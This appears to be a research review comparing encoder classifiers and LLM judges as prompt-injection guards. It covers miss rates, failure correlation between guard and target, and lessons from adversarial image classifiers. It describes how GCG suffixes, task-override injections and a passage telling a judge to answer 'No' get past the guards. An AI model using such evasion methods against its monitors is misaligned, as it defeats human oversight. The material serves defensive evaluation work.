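With $\lambda = 2$, the loss is lowest at $f_A = 0.75$, so minimizing it moves the score toward a value the guard blocks instead of below 0.5, where the guard would let the prompt through. Leong's attack failed on 14 of 20 prompts, and in 9 of those cases the score had stopped between 0.745 and 0.758. Most of the 14 failures therefore reflect a poor choice of objective rather than a strong defence. On another pair of checkpoints, the attack failed on only 3 of 10 prompts.

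The weakness that a suffix exploits may exist in more models than the suffix can fool. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, an ICML 2026 study, traced how GCG fools four BERT-family classifiers. By replacing selected internal activations and observing how the verdict changed, the researchers found that a misleading signal forms in the early layers at the positions of the suffix tokens, and that attention then carries it to the rest of the text. Suffixes from independent GCG runs acted through the same small set of neurons. After working out what those neurons respond to, the researchers wrote readable texts that exploit the same weakness, and these texts also fooled NVIDIA's NemoGuard monitors, which are roughly ten times larger.

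This complicates the overfitting explanation. A particular string may depend on one set of weights but exploit a shortcut that other guards share. The shortcut would be a surface feature that the classifier has learned to treat as a sign of safety, and other guards may have learned it from similar training data. If so, changing the architecture but not the data might leave the shortcut in place. An attacker could then use gradients on a public encoder to find the shortcut and express it in plain words to get past a private guard. But the researchers aimed their readable texts only at monitors, and an injection built on such a shortcut would still have to steer the target model.

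## Whether encoder and decoder guards miss the same fluent injections

A fluent injection isn't fitted to one model the way an optimized suffix is, so when two guards both miss the same injection, the cause is probably something they share. Despite their different designs, an encoder and a decoder can share a good deal, such as training data, a definition of an attack, or a lack of information about the user's task.

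The evidence suggests that whether a guard is an encoder or a decoder matters less than how the developer turned the model into a guard. Small classifiers fine-tuned on labelled attacks tend to fail differently from large general-purpose models that answer a question about the text. Most comparisons between encoder and decoder guards in effect compare these two approaches.

### Four guards on the same documents

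Biswas gave the same inputs to Protect AI's detector, both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and an LLM judge running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each guard's threshold was the score that 1% of 399 harmless prompts exceeded. The documents came from BIPIA, a public benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and similar material. Sixty documents contained injected text that promoted a scam or misinformation. Another 150 contained text that overrode the target's task by demanding an answer in emoji, Base64, a cipher, reversed text or another language. Another 778 documents were clean.

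| Guard | Direct injections missed | Harmful content in a document missed | Task overrides in a document missed | Clean documents blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's detector | 55% | 65% | 69% | 40% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 53% | 22% | 69% | 15% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 84% | 90% | 97% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 31% | 47% | 80.5% | 0.1% |

All four guards did worst on task overrides, which Biswas calls a blind spot across detector types. If that is right, adding a decoder guard to an encoder guard would do little against such injections.

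However, similar miss rates don't prove that the guards missed the same attacks. Protect AI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 104 of the 150 overrides, but Protect AI's detector missed more of the emoji injections (22 against 16) and fewer of the Base64 ones (17 against 22). Biswas doesn't report which attacks each guard missed, but based on the counts by category, the two guards could have anywhere from 58 to 96 misses in common.

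The last column makes the comparison harder still. Protect AI's detector blocked 31% of the documents with an override and 40% of the clean ones, so it wasn't detecting these injections, and any overlap between its misses and another guard's would be mostly accidental. The judge blocked 19.5% of the documents with an override and only about one in 778 clean documents. It missed more of the injections than two of the encoders did, but a document it blocked was far more likely to contain an override.

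The documents were also very short. In Biswas's length check, inputs with an injected instruction had a median length of 19 tokens, which leaves little room for other text. The results may not hold for a supplier's email of several hundred words.

### A bad threshold and a bad ranking

A guard can miss an attack because its threshold is in the wrong place or because its scores don't separate attacks from harmless text. AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, measures only the second problem because it doesn't depend on the threshold. If every attack scored 0.02 and every harmless text 0.001, AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.03 would miss every attack.

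On task overrides, the judge had an AUROC of 0.91, so it usually ranked an injected document above a clean one. The encoders ranged from 0.42 to 0.62. Protect AI's detector, at 0.42, ranked clean documents above injected ones slightly more often than not. About four unusual prompts out of 399 determined the judge's threshold, which was too high for documents, but a developer could lower it.

Biswas tested whether better thresholds would help the encoders by resetting them so that each encoder blocked 1% of the clean documents. Protect AI's detector then missed 99.3% of the overrides, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 96.0%, and the smaller one missed all of them. The encoders did worse than before because their original thresholds had caught attacks only by also blocking many clean documents.

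Biswas didn't reset the judge's threshold in the same way, and an AUROC of 0.91 says surprisingly little about what would happen. Let $r$ be the share of attacks the judge would catch while blocking 1% of clean documents. Blocking more clean documents can't reduce the share it catches, so the share is at least $r$ over the remaining 99% of the range, and

$$0.99\,r \le 0.909, \qquad \text{so} \quad r \le 0.92$$

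The judge would therefore miss between 8% and 80.5% of the overrides. The upper limit is its miss rate at the existing stricter threshold. Every encoder missed more than that at 1% false positives, but the range is too wide to show that a new threshold would make this judge a good guard.

*Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger judge, based on GPT-5.1, on 1,000 other BIPIA examples. The judge missed 24% of the attacks and blocked 1.8% of the benign texts. These figures aren't directly comparable with Biswas's because the sample included kinds of injection that Biswas had left out, but they suggest that a prompted decoder can detect most injections of this general type.

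### What the encoders respond to

To find out why the encoders miss so much, Biswas independently varied whether an instruction's wording was harmful or harmless and whether it appeared alone or inside a document. A guard that recognizes injections should score an instruction higher inside a document, where instructions to the assistant don't belong, than alone, where it could be a user's request. The table gives the average scores.

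| Guard | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's detector | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Placing the instruction in a document lowered the score in five of the six comparisons and barely raised it in the other. Biswas concludes that the encoders respond to surface content and not to whether someone has planted an instruction. The results for the larger Prompt Guard 2 fit this conclusion well, since harmful wording raised its score far more than placement in a document changed it. The results for Protect AI's detector fit less well, because a harmless command on its own scored more than twice as high as a harmful one. The detector seems to react to some feature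 of bare commands other than their harmfulness.

These averages don't show how many attacks each guard missed, because a few high scores can raise an average while most of the attacks pass. Even a low average can be high enough to trigger a block. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, just below its average of 0.005 for harmless instructions in documents.

A document also makes the input longer, and length alone might lower the score. To control for this, Biswas surrounded the same harmless instructions with either a coherent document or neutral padding of equal length. At 600 characters, Protect AI's detector gave an average score of 0.007 with the document and 0.600 with the padding, so length can't explain the drop. Ordinary prose around the instruction seems to make this detector classify the whole text as ordinary. Prompt Guard 2's scores stayed near zero with both.

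The two vendors' encoders therefore miss the same type of injection for somewhat different reasons. Biswas calls this analysis exploratory and didn't run either test on the judge. We don't know whether the judge would also miss an instruction placed in a long, coherent email, or whether a decoder trained on the same labelled data as these encoders would behave like them.

### Text addressed to the guard

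Encoder and decoder guards differed most clearly when Biswas added a short passage to about 210 malicious inputs. The passage said that the content was verified as safe and instructed the classifier to answer "No".

| Guard | Missed before | Missed after | Newly missed | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 71% | 81% | 31 | 10 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 56% | 4% | 0 | 108 |
| Protect AI's detector | 68% | 19% | 0 | 104 |

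The passage worked on the judge as an injection, but unreliably, since the judge now flagged 10 attacks that it had previously missed. An encoder outputs only a label, so it writes no answer that the passage could dictate. The passage just added more text in the style of an attack, which raised the encoder's scores. Google had warned of the judge's weakness to injection in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested a similar judge.

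This is a good reason to run an encoder next to a judge. Prompt Guard 2 missed only 9 of the 210 inputs with the added passage, so at most nine would get through if the application blocked anything that either guard flagged. An encoder costs little to run and would catch this crude attack on the more expensive judge.

The numbers overstate the benefit, because an attacker who suspects an encoder can leave the passage out. The guards then return to their original miss rates, and how much their misses overlap is unknown. Subtler wording might also influence the judge without triggering the encoder. The attacker model in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, which learned to evade a GPT-4o-mini judge, also evaded these two encoders.

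The encoders' sensitivity to wording also causes false alarms. On 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, Protect AI's detector blocked 46%, the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 blocked 19% and 13%, and the judge blocked 3%.

Running the judge only when the encoder is unsure would use less compute than running both every time, but it would lose much of the benefit. The attacks that the encoders missed had average scores between about 0.001 and 0.007, well below even these low thresholds, so the application could rarely tell from the encoder's score when to consult the judge.

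### Attacks that only one type catches

Biswas's totals don't show how often an encoder catches an ordinary injection that a judge misses. Shire and Kim tested encoders and a small Llama Guard, which is a decoder, but reported the two kinds separately and under different operating conditions. Zhang and colleagues provide a more useful comparison because they ran a range of detectors on the same 450 requests. These included a DeBERTa-v3-base classifier they fine-tuned themselves and judges running on GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, both now old models. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

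| | Number | DeBERTa | GPT-4o judge | GPT-5.1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: instructions hidden in complex documents | 146 | 53 | 20 | 27 |
| Missed: misuse of the assistant's tools | 42 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Missed: theft of information | 41 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Missed: direct overrides | 26 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked: benign requests | 195 | 64 | 4 | 14 |

The encoder and the GPT-4o judge missed partly different attacks. The encoder caught all nine tool attacks that the judge missed, and the judge caught at least 33 of the hidden instructions that the encoder missed. At most 21 of the 255 attacks can have got past both guards, compared with the 30 that got past the judge.

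DeBERTa probably detects something in the tool attacks that the judge misses, unless it blocks text about tools much more readily than other text. It blocked a third of the benign requests, and a guard that blocks too much will always catch some attacks that a guard that blocks less would miss. But blocking a third of all texts at random would have caught only about three of the nine tool attacks the judge missed.

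The two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, also disagreed with each other. GPT-4o caught at least 13 attacks that GPT-5.1 missed, even though both are decoders from the same company and did the same job. We should therefore expect some disagreement between any two guards, and only disagreement beyond that could be due to architecture.

These differences are also hard to turn into a better defence. Blocking every request that either DeBERTa or the GPT-4o judge flagged would have stopped at least 64 of the 195 benign requests. A majority vote among the smaller detectors missed 25% of the attacks, compared with 11.8% for the judge alone. SCOUT, the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, predicts from similar past examples which detectors will be right about each input, and uses the judge if the chosen detectors disagree too much. It missed only 6.3% of the attacks but blocked 7.2% of the benign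 requests, compared with 2.1% for the judge.

A single judge can also miss fewer attacks while raising more false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five most similar labelled examples with each input, it missed 2.7% of the attacks and blocked 13.3% of the benign requests. They built and labelled the benchmark themselves, and they didn't test attackers who adapt to the system.

### Shared training data

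Guards with different architectures could still have similar gaps if most developers train them on the same public collections of attacks. Silverstein, Golub and colleagues argue in *SusFactor* that open-source safety classifiers draw on a small and heavily overlapping pool of public datasets, which tends to leave shared blind spots. They make this argument in support of their own guard at 0DIN, which pays security researchers for reports of attacks on language models.

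SusFactor is a 560-million-parameter encoder. Its developers trained it on 68,935 prompts, 3,426 of which were attacks from their private collection. They trained a second version without those attacks and tested both on 338 jailbreaks that had succeeded against open chat models. The first version missed 12.1% of the jailbreaks, and the second missed 77.5%.

The size of this effect is partly due to the threshold. Both versions used a threshold of 0.5, at which the reduced version flagged almost nothing. It flagged only 1% of benign prompts, compared with 9% for the full version. But AUROC also fell from 0.954 to 0.733 without the private data, so that data did improve the ranking. The experiment trained each version only once.

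The result is much weaker for fluent attacks. Without the private data, the miss rate for jailbreaks with optimized suffixes rose from about 12% to between 85% and 96%. The miss rate for PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request as plausible prose, rose only from 11.6% to 31.9%. Silverstein and colleagues think public data already cover PAIR's style well.

Comparing the reduced SusFactor with Prompt Guard 2, another encoder, gives evidence against the idea that encoders share a blind spot. 0DIN reports that Prompt Guard 2 missed about 80% of the PAIR jailbreaks but only about 2% of those with suffixes from DSN, a relative of GCG. The reduced SusFactor had the opposite weakness. A different mix of training examples therefore seems able to reverse what a guard misses without changing the type of network. These results concern only jailbreaks, since SusFactor's developers did not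 design it to find injections in documents.

Comparing two guards built on the same network gives better evidence that training data matters. Protect AI's detector and Zhang and colleagues' classifier both start from DeBERTa-v3-base. On Biswas's BIPIA documents, Protect AI's detector ranked attacks no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues trained their classifier on injections from BIPIA and similar sources, and it classified 93.2% of new BIPIA examples correctly, compared with 87.3% for the GPT-5.1 judge. The two BIPIA samples differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. An encoder can evidently learn to detect injections in documents if its developer trains it on such injections.

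A fine-tuned encoder may miss kinds of injection it wasn't trained on, and so may a decoder fine-tuned in the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, to label requests as attacks or benign. It missed 2.4% of the attacks on their own benchmark, but 53% on BIPIA, 75% on a second set of injections in retrieved documents, and 66% on a test of conflicting instructions. The GPT-5.1 judge, which had no such fine-tuning, missed 24%, 12% and 5% on the last three tests. The two models blocked similarly few benign texts on BIPIA and the second set of injections.

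A decoder fine-tuned on a narrow set of labelled attacks behaved much more like the encoder guards than like a prompted decoder. A developer who adds such a decoder to an encoder guard for diversity may still have much the same gaps, particularly if both guards were trained on the same datasets.

### What counts as an attack

Guards can also miss the same text because their developers don't consider it an attack. For example, a polite request for an answer in emoji falls outside Meta's definition of an attack for Prompt Guard 2, and changing the architecture wouldn't make a guard trained on that definition block it.

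Jeon and colleagues measured how much the definition matters when they had seven judges label the answers of chat models as harmful or safe. These were judgments about outputs, not injections, but the same question arises. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement between two judges, $p_o$, for the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two judges each flag half of the answers, they will agree on 50% by chance, so 60% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.2.

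Two of the judges ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions and scoring rules. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.033. Another two, one on GPT-4o-mini and one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a kappa of 0.668. The judges' criteria seem to have affected agreement more than their models did, though the low kappa may partly reflect how one judge's graded score was converted to a yes-or-no label.

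Jeon and colleagues then trained encoders on the majority verdict of the seven judges. This is a sensible way to get a guard that takes little compute to run, but an encoder trained on decoders' verdicts also learns their mistakes. If a developer paired such an encoder with one of those judges, the two would differ in architecture but could still miss many of the same texts.

Two decoders can also give very different results on the same prompts. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard and WildGuard, another decoder fine-tuned for safety, on 100 harmful prompts written in fullwidth characters, which look like ordinary letters with extra space around them. Llama Guard blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none. Llama Guard also blocked about half of the harmless prompts in those characters, so part of its success came from blocking unusual text in general. The experiment doesn't separate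 the effects of the underlying models, the training data and the training objective.

### Missing context and size

The text contained most of the information needed to detect the task overrides, but the encoders didn't use it. None of Biswas's four guards received the user's request, and the judge, with no more context than the encoders, still ranked the injected documents above the clean ones 91% of the time. Not having the request therefore doesn't explain most of the missed overrides.

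Context may matter more for false alarms. The benchmark built by Zhang and colleagues includes 105 benign requests that contain instructions consistent with the user's goal. DeBERTa blocked 42% of them and the GPT-4o judge blocked 3%. Each input comes with the assistant's policy and the user's goal, and a judge that reads this context has an advantage unrelated to being a decoder.

Finally, Biswas's encoders differ in size from the judge, which has 7 billion parameters. Biswas found that the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed many more injections than the larger one. For task overrides, most of that gap disappears when both guards block 1% of clean documents, because the smaller then misses 100% and the larger 96%. For scams and misinformation, the larger model was clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.894 compared with 0.694.

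Larger decoder guards aren't reliably better either. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared fifteen guards, and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scored lower on most measures than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. The DeBERTa classifier that beat the GPT-5.1 judge on BIPIA has about 184 million parameters. Size probably matters most for a guard that has no labelled attacks to learn from. A prompted judge has to work out from its general training what a prompt injection is, and a small model may not have learned enough to do that.

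## How to measure whether guard and target fail independently

An attack that passes the guard does no harm unless it also works on the target. Measuring what a guard contributes therefore requires comparing the attacks it misses with those that work on the target.

### The independence ratio

Pick an attack at random from a fixed set. Let $M$ be the event that the guard misses it, and $S$ the event that it succeeds on the target with no guard in place. End-to-end success is $P(M \cap S)$, the probability of both. If the two models fail independently, this equals $P(M)\,P(S)$, so the ratio

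$$R = \frac{P(M \cap S)}{P(M)\,P(S)} = \frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(S)}$$

is 1. If $R$ is 1.5, attacks that pass the guard are one and a half times as likely to work as the average attack in the set, and the guard protects less than its miss rate suggests. If $R$ is 0.5, they are half as likely to work, and it protects more.

A ratio of 1 is a low standard. A guard that tossed a coin for each email would meet it exactly, because its verdicts would not depend on the target. A guard that blocked every attack that works on the target and passed only attacks that fail would have a ratio of zero.

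The ratio also has a ceiling. End-to-end success can't exceed $P(M)$ or $P(S)$, so

$$R \le \frac{1}{\max\big(P(M),\,P(S)\big)}$$

A guard that misses 95% of attacks can't have a ratio above 1.05, however similar it is to the target. A ratio near 1 is therefore informative only if the guard catches a fair share of attacks.

### Two guards and 210 documents

Biswas published all the figures needed to compute the ratio for the 210 documents with injected instructions. The target, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, obeyed 41% of the injections without a guard. The last three rows are calculated from the counts that the published rates imply.

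| | Protect AI's detector | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 143 of 210 (0.68) | 117 of 210 (0.56) |
| End-to-end success, observed | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| End-to-end success if independent | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Ratio | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| Largest possible ratio | 1.47 | 1.79 |

If the guard and the target failed independently, about 59 attacks would get past Protect AI's detector and work on the target, and about 55 did. For Prompt Guard 2, the expected number was 48 and the actual number was about 52. The guards and the target therefore failed almost independently on this fixed set.

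A guard that fails independently of the target can still miss most attacks. Independence means only that the guard stops attacks that work on the target at about the same rate as attacks that don't. Protect AI's detector let through 64% of the 86 or so injections that worked on the target, and Prompt Guard 2 let through 60%. Both guards also stopped fewer than half of the injections that failed on the target.

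Biswas concludes that the guards offer no selective protection because the success rates of missed and caught attacks have overlapping confidence intervals, but overlap is weak evidence that the rates are equal. With Prompt Guard 2, 44% of the missed attacks worked, compared with 37% of the caught ones, so missed attacks were about 1.2 times as likely to work. A standard 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.7, which is consistent with independence but also with a dependence strong enough to matter.

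The result for Protect AI's detector also has a less interesting explanation. Its verdicts had little to do with these injections, and nearly arbitrary verdicts will be independent of almost anything.

### Pooling different kinds of attack

A ratio for a whole set can differ from the ratio for each kind of attack in it. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the guard misses text $x$, and $s(x)$ the probability that $x$ works on the target. If the two outcomes are independent for each individual text, then over the whole set

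$$P(M \cap S) = P(M)\,P(S) + \mathrm{Cov}\big(m(x),\, s(x)\big)$$

The covariance is positive if the attacks that the guard tends to miss also tend to work on the target. Suppose half the attacks in a set are fluent, with a miss rate of 80% and a success rate of 60%, and the other half are jumbled, with both rates at 20%. Within each half, the models fail independently. Over the whole set, the guard misses 50% of attacks and 40% succeed against the target, so independence would predict 20% end-to-end success, but the actual rate is 26%. The ratio of actual to predicted success is 1.3, and all the dependence comes from the difference between fluent and jumbled text.

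Conversely, the total can hide a strong dependence within each kind of attack. Biswas's set shows no sign of this. Multiplying the guard's miss rate by the attack success rate on the smaller Qwen target within each of the seven categories, then combining the results, gives about 26% for Protect AI's detector and 20% for Prompt Guard 2. Multiplying the overall rates gives 26% and 21%. Each category's success rate is based on only 13 attacks, so this check could miss a moderate effect.

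A benchmark that mixes GCG suffixes with fluent injections needs this kind of breakdown more than Biswas's set does, because guards and targets respond so differently to the two kinds of attack.

### What selection does to the prediction

All these figures come from attacks fixed in advance. An attacker who can test texts on both models will keep the ones that work against both and make the next batch similar to them.

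In an invented example, an attacker writes 1,000 injections: 900 blunt commands and 100 ordinary business requests. The guard misses 10% of the commands and 90% of the requests, and the target obeys 40% of each. In the first round, 72 injections pass the guard and work. Half of them are business requests, up from a tenth of the original batch. After each of the first two rounds, the attacker writes 1,000 new injections with the same mix of commands and requests as that round's successful injections.

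| Round | Commands | Requests | Guard misses | Target obeys | Both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 18% | 40% | 7.2% | 1 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 900 | 82% | 40% | 32.8% | 1 |

End-to-end success more than quadruples while the ratio stays the same. The models still fail independently on every batch, but the 18% miss rate was for the original mixture, which the attacker has changed. If the attacker sent the 72 survivors to another company with the same two models, nearly all of them would work, and the ratio would still be about 1.

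Biswas's rewriting experiment shows on real models that the ratio of observed to predicted success can be close to 1 even when the guard misses almost every attack. Prompt Guard 2 missed 99% of the rewritten versions chosen to evade it. For those versions, independence predicts 15.2% end-to-end success, and the observed rate was 15.4%.

The ratio affects how long an attacker takes to find a first text that works. At 7.2% end-to-end success, an attacker who tries texts at random needs about 14 attempts on average. If the ratio were 0.5 instead of 1, the average would be about 28. Independence between guard and target somewhat delays an attacker with feedback, but the attacker's later attempts will usually be better than the first ones.

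### How much two guards can overlap

The same arithmetic applies to an application that runs two guards and blocks whatever either of them flags. On the 150 task overrides, Protect AI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69%. Let $A$ and $B$ be their misses. The share of attacks that at least one guard misses is $P(A) + P(B) - P(A \cap B)$, and it can't exceed 1, so

$$P(A \cap B) \ge 0.69 + 0.69 - 1 = 0.38$$

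The joint miss rate also can't exceed either guard's own miss rate, so it is at most 0.69. If the guards' misses are independent, the joint rate is $0.69^2 \approx 0.48$. Given these limits, adding the second guard could cut the miss rate nearly in half or leave it unchanged, and the published rates aren't enough to tell which. Biswas's counts by category lower the upper limit slightly, to 0.64.

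The combined false alarm rate is also bounded. Leong points out that when an application blocks whatever any guard flags, this rate lies between the highest individual rate and the sum of the individual rates. On Biswas's clean documents the individual rates were 40% and 15%, so the pair would block between 40% and 54%, or 48% if their false alarms are independent. A joint miss rate near 0.38 would make the second guard look valuable, but the application would still block at least four in ten clean documents.

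Any comparison of pairs should therefore hold the combined false alarm rate fixed. Leong's results on adding more guards don't hold it fixed, as the preprint acknowledges, so part of the gain from a second or third guard may come from blocking more text of every kind.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers asked the same questions about image classifiers nearly a decade ago. In that work, an adversarial example is an image with small changes, often invisible to a person, that make a classifier mislabel it. Other classifiers also mislabel many of these images.

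Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tried to measure how much of the space of successful attacks two models share. For a small change to an image, the classifier's loss rises roughly in proportion to how far the change points along the gradient. Suppose a change of the permitted size has to achieve only a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest possible rise to fool the model. Then the number of mutually perpendicular directions that all work is

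$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor$$

up to the number of dimensions in the input. If half the largest rise is enough, there are 4 such directions, and if a fifth is enough, there are 25. The more directions fool each model, the likelier it is that some fool both.

On two simple networks that classify handwritten digits, about 44 perpendicular directions per image fooled the source network, and about 25 of those also fooled the other. On two convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, the numbers were 15 and 2. Even then, random combinations of the directions fooled the source network 80% of the time and the other one 63% of the time.

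They also compared logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks, which are much less alike than an encoder and a decoder. For most pairs, the two models' decision boundaries were closer to each other than to the images being classified, so a change that pushed an image well past one boundary would usually cross the other too. This is the strongest precedent for doubting that giving the guard a different architecture protects the target.

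But attacks don't always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues built a modified set of digit images on which attacks failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models, even though both were vulnerable to direct attack. Whether attacks transfer depends on the data and on what each model learns from it.

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that attacks transfer because different models tend to learn the same patterns from training data, ones that predict the label well but that a small change can destroy or imitate. Demontis and colleagues, also in 2019, emphasized the complexity of the models and the similarity of their gradients more. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* cites both as rival accounts from computer vision. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, notes that some researchers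 had attributed transfer to similar weights, but that models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were later found not to have them.

The feature-based account fits what researchers have found about guards better than the geometric one does. Two image classifiers receive the same pixels, and an attacker can change each pixel by a tiny amount. With text, an attacker can only swap whole tokens, and the two models' tokenizers may differ, so a direction that works against both models may not correspond to any text. Two models can share features without sharing an input format. For example, an encoder and a decoder that both learned to treat ordinary business prose as safe would miss the same malicious email for the same reason.

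### Combining weak detectors

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tests whether several weak defences together make a strong one. One of its experiments combines three detectors, developed separately by other researchers, to protect an image classifier. One is a separate classifier that takes the image itself as input, another uses the inner layers of the protected network, and the third estimates whether the network's final hidden layer looks normal. For images made to fool one detector, the table gives the share that also fooled the others.

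| Detector under attack | Image detector fooled | Inner-layer detector fooled | Final-layer detector fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Final-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Almost every image that fooled one of the other detectors also fooled the final-layer detector, but images made for the final-layer detector rarely fooled the others. Measuring transfer in only one direction would therefore misrepresent how independent two detectors are. Leong found that no suffix made on DeBERTa changed Llama Guard's verdict, but this doesn't show how suffixes made on Llama Guard would affect DeBERTa.

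He and colleagues then attacked all three at once. If $D_j(x)$ is the score of detector $j$, an alarm from any detector corresponds to a high value of

$$D(x) = \max_j D_j(x)$$

so an attacker can treat the three as a single detector and lower that one number. Fooling the classifier alone took an average change of 0.11, measured as the distance between the two images, and evading all three detectors as well took 0.18. That is an increase of about 60%, but the change was still imperceptible.

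They attribute the small gain to transfer between the detectors. Transfer can't fully explain it, though, because even the detectors with transfer rates of 18% and 21% did little to stop the joint attack. Low transfer protects only against an attacker who ignores the detector, and He and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of every model.

Two other combinations in the same study gave mixed results. An ensemble of specialist classifiers raised the change needed for a successful attack by 81% on handwritten digits. Combining two methods that simplify the image before classifying it raised the needed change by 23% on digits, compared with the better method alone, but lowered it on colour photographs.

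*ATHENA* (2020) later pursued diversity more deliberately, training many classifiers, each on images altered in a different way, and combining their outputs, for instance by majority vote. It reports that two or three alterations rarely cover every type of attack, and argues that classifiers in larger and more varied collections compensate for each other's weaknesses. The variety comes from the classifiers' inputs, not their architectures. The nearest equivalent for a guard would be to score both the original email and a paraphrase of it.

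*PubDef* (2023) trains a classifier specifically against attacks that transfer from public models. It tests the classifier on 264 attacks, from 24 source models and 11 attack methods, and concludes that training on a few of them is enough to capture the region where such attacks lie. If something similar holds for guards, a developer could get much of the benefit of diversity by training on attacks made against the well-known public guards, but only against attackers who depend on transfer.

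### Correlated errors among language models

More recent studies have measured whether language models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions, without an attacker. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

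In the larger collection, sharing a base architecture raised the agreement between two models by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. According to the same regression, two models that are both two standard deviations more accurate than average agree on their errors about 15 points more often than two average models, even if they share neither architecture nor company. Kim and colleagues add that concurrent work by Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

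So mixing architectures reduces shared errors somewhat, but two good models from different companies may still share more errors than two mediocre ones from the same family. "Architecture" in this study means the base design of a chat model, such as Llama or Qwen. All these models generate text, so the figures are not direct evidence about encoders.

The measure doesn't carry over to guards either. A guard has only two verdicts, so two guards that both miss an attack necessarily give the same wrong answer. The more relevant measure for guards is how often both are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a comparable result for 37 models, which all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Even if each model had missed 80% of the questions, independent errors would have produced only about three such cases. Some questions may have had faulty answer keys, but differences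 in difficulty alone would produce many more than that. Injections probably differ in difficulty too, in which case even two guards with unrelated designs would both miss the hardest ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, and the failing models did choose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But a majority vote can be less accurate than its best model even when errors are independent. If three models are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 79% of the time. To show that correlation is responsible, a study has to compare the vote's accuracy with the accuracy expected from independent errors.

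None of this research tests a guard against a target, where the guard's error is misjudging a text and the target's is obeying one. Two models can share many wrong beliefs about Colombian law even if the texts that mislead the first as a classifier are no better than other texts at getting the second to obey.

### An experiment that would isolate architecture

Existing guards differ in architecture, training data, size and definition of an attack, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of architecture. That requires guards that differ only in architecture, and suitable base models already exist. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) released pairs of encoders and decoders with between 17 million and 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair share the same training data, layers and settings. They differ only in whether the model processes text in both directions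 or left to right, and whether it was trained to fill in hidden tokens or predict the next one.

A researcher could fine-tune both members of a pair on the same labelled injections, several times each with different random seeds, and repeat the process with a separate collection of injections. That gives four informative comparisons:

| Guards compared | What differs |
|---|---|
| Two encoders, same labelled data | Random seed |
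| Encoder and decoder, same labelled data | Reading direction and pretraining task |
| Two encoders, separate labelled data | Labelled data |
| Encoder and decoder, separate labelled data | Both of the above |

The essential control is a pair of encoders that differ only in their seed. If an encoder and a decoder share 70% of their misses, we can conclude little about the effect of architecture until we know whether the two encoders share 72% or 95%. Both models in a pair use the same tokenizer, so measuring its effect would require a separate comparison.

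Guards of equal size may not classify equally well. Weller and colleagues found that encoders are better at classification, and that an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion on a standard test of sentence understanding, even after the decoder was trained further to behave more like an encoder. The encoder guard might therefore catch more attacks because it is the better classifier. Comparing the guards at several thresholds, including one at which their miss rates match, would separate this advantage from any difference in independence.

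The evaluation should then test each guard on the same attacks against several targets that differ in model family and in how well they resist injection. A copy of one target, fine-tuned to act as a guard, would be a useful addition because it is as similar as a guard can be to the model it protects.

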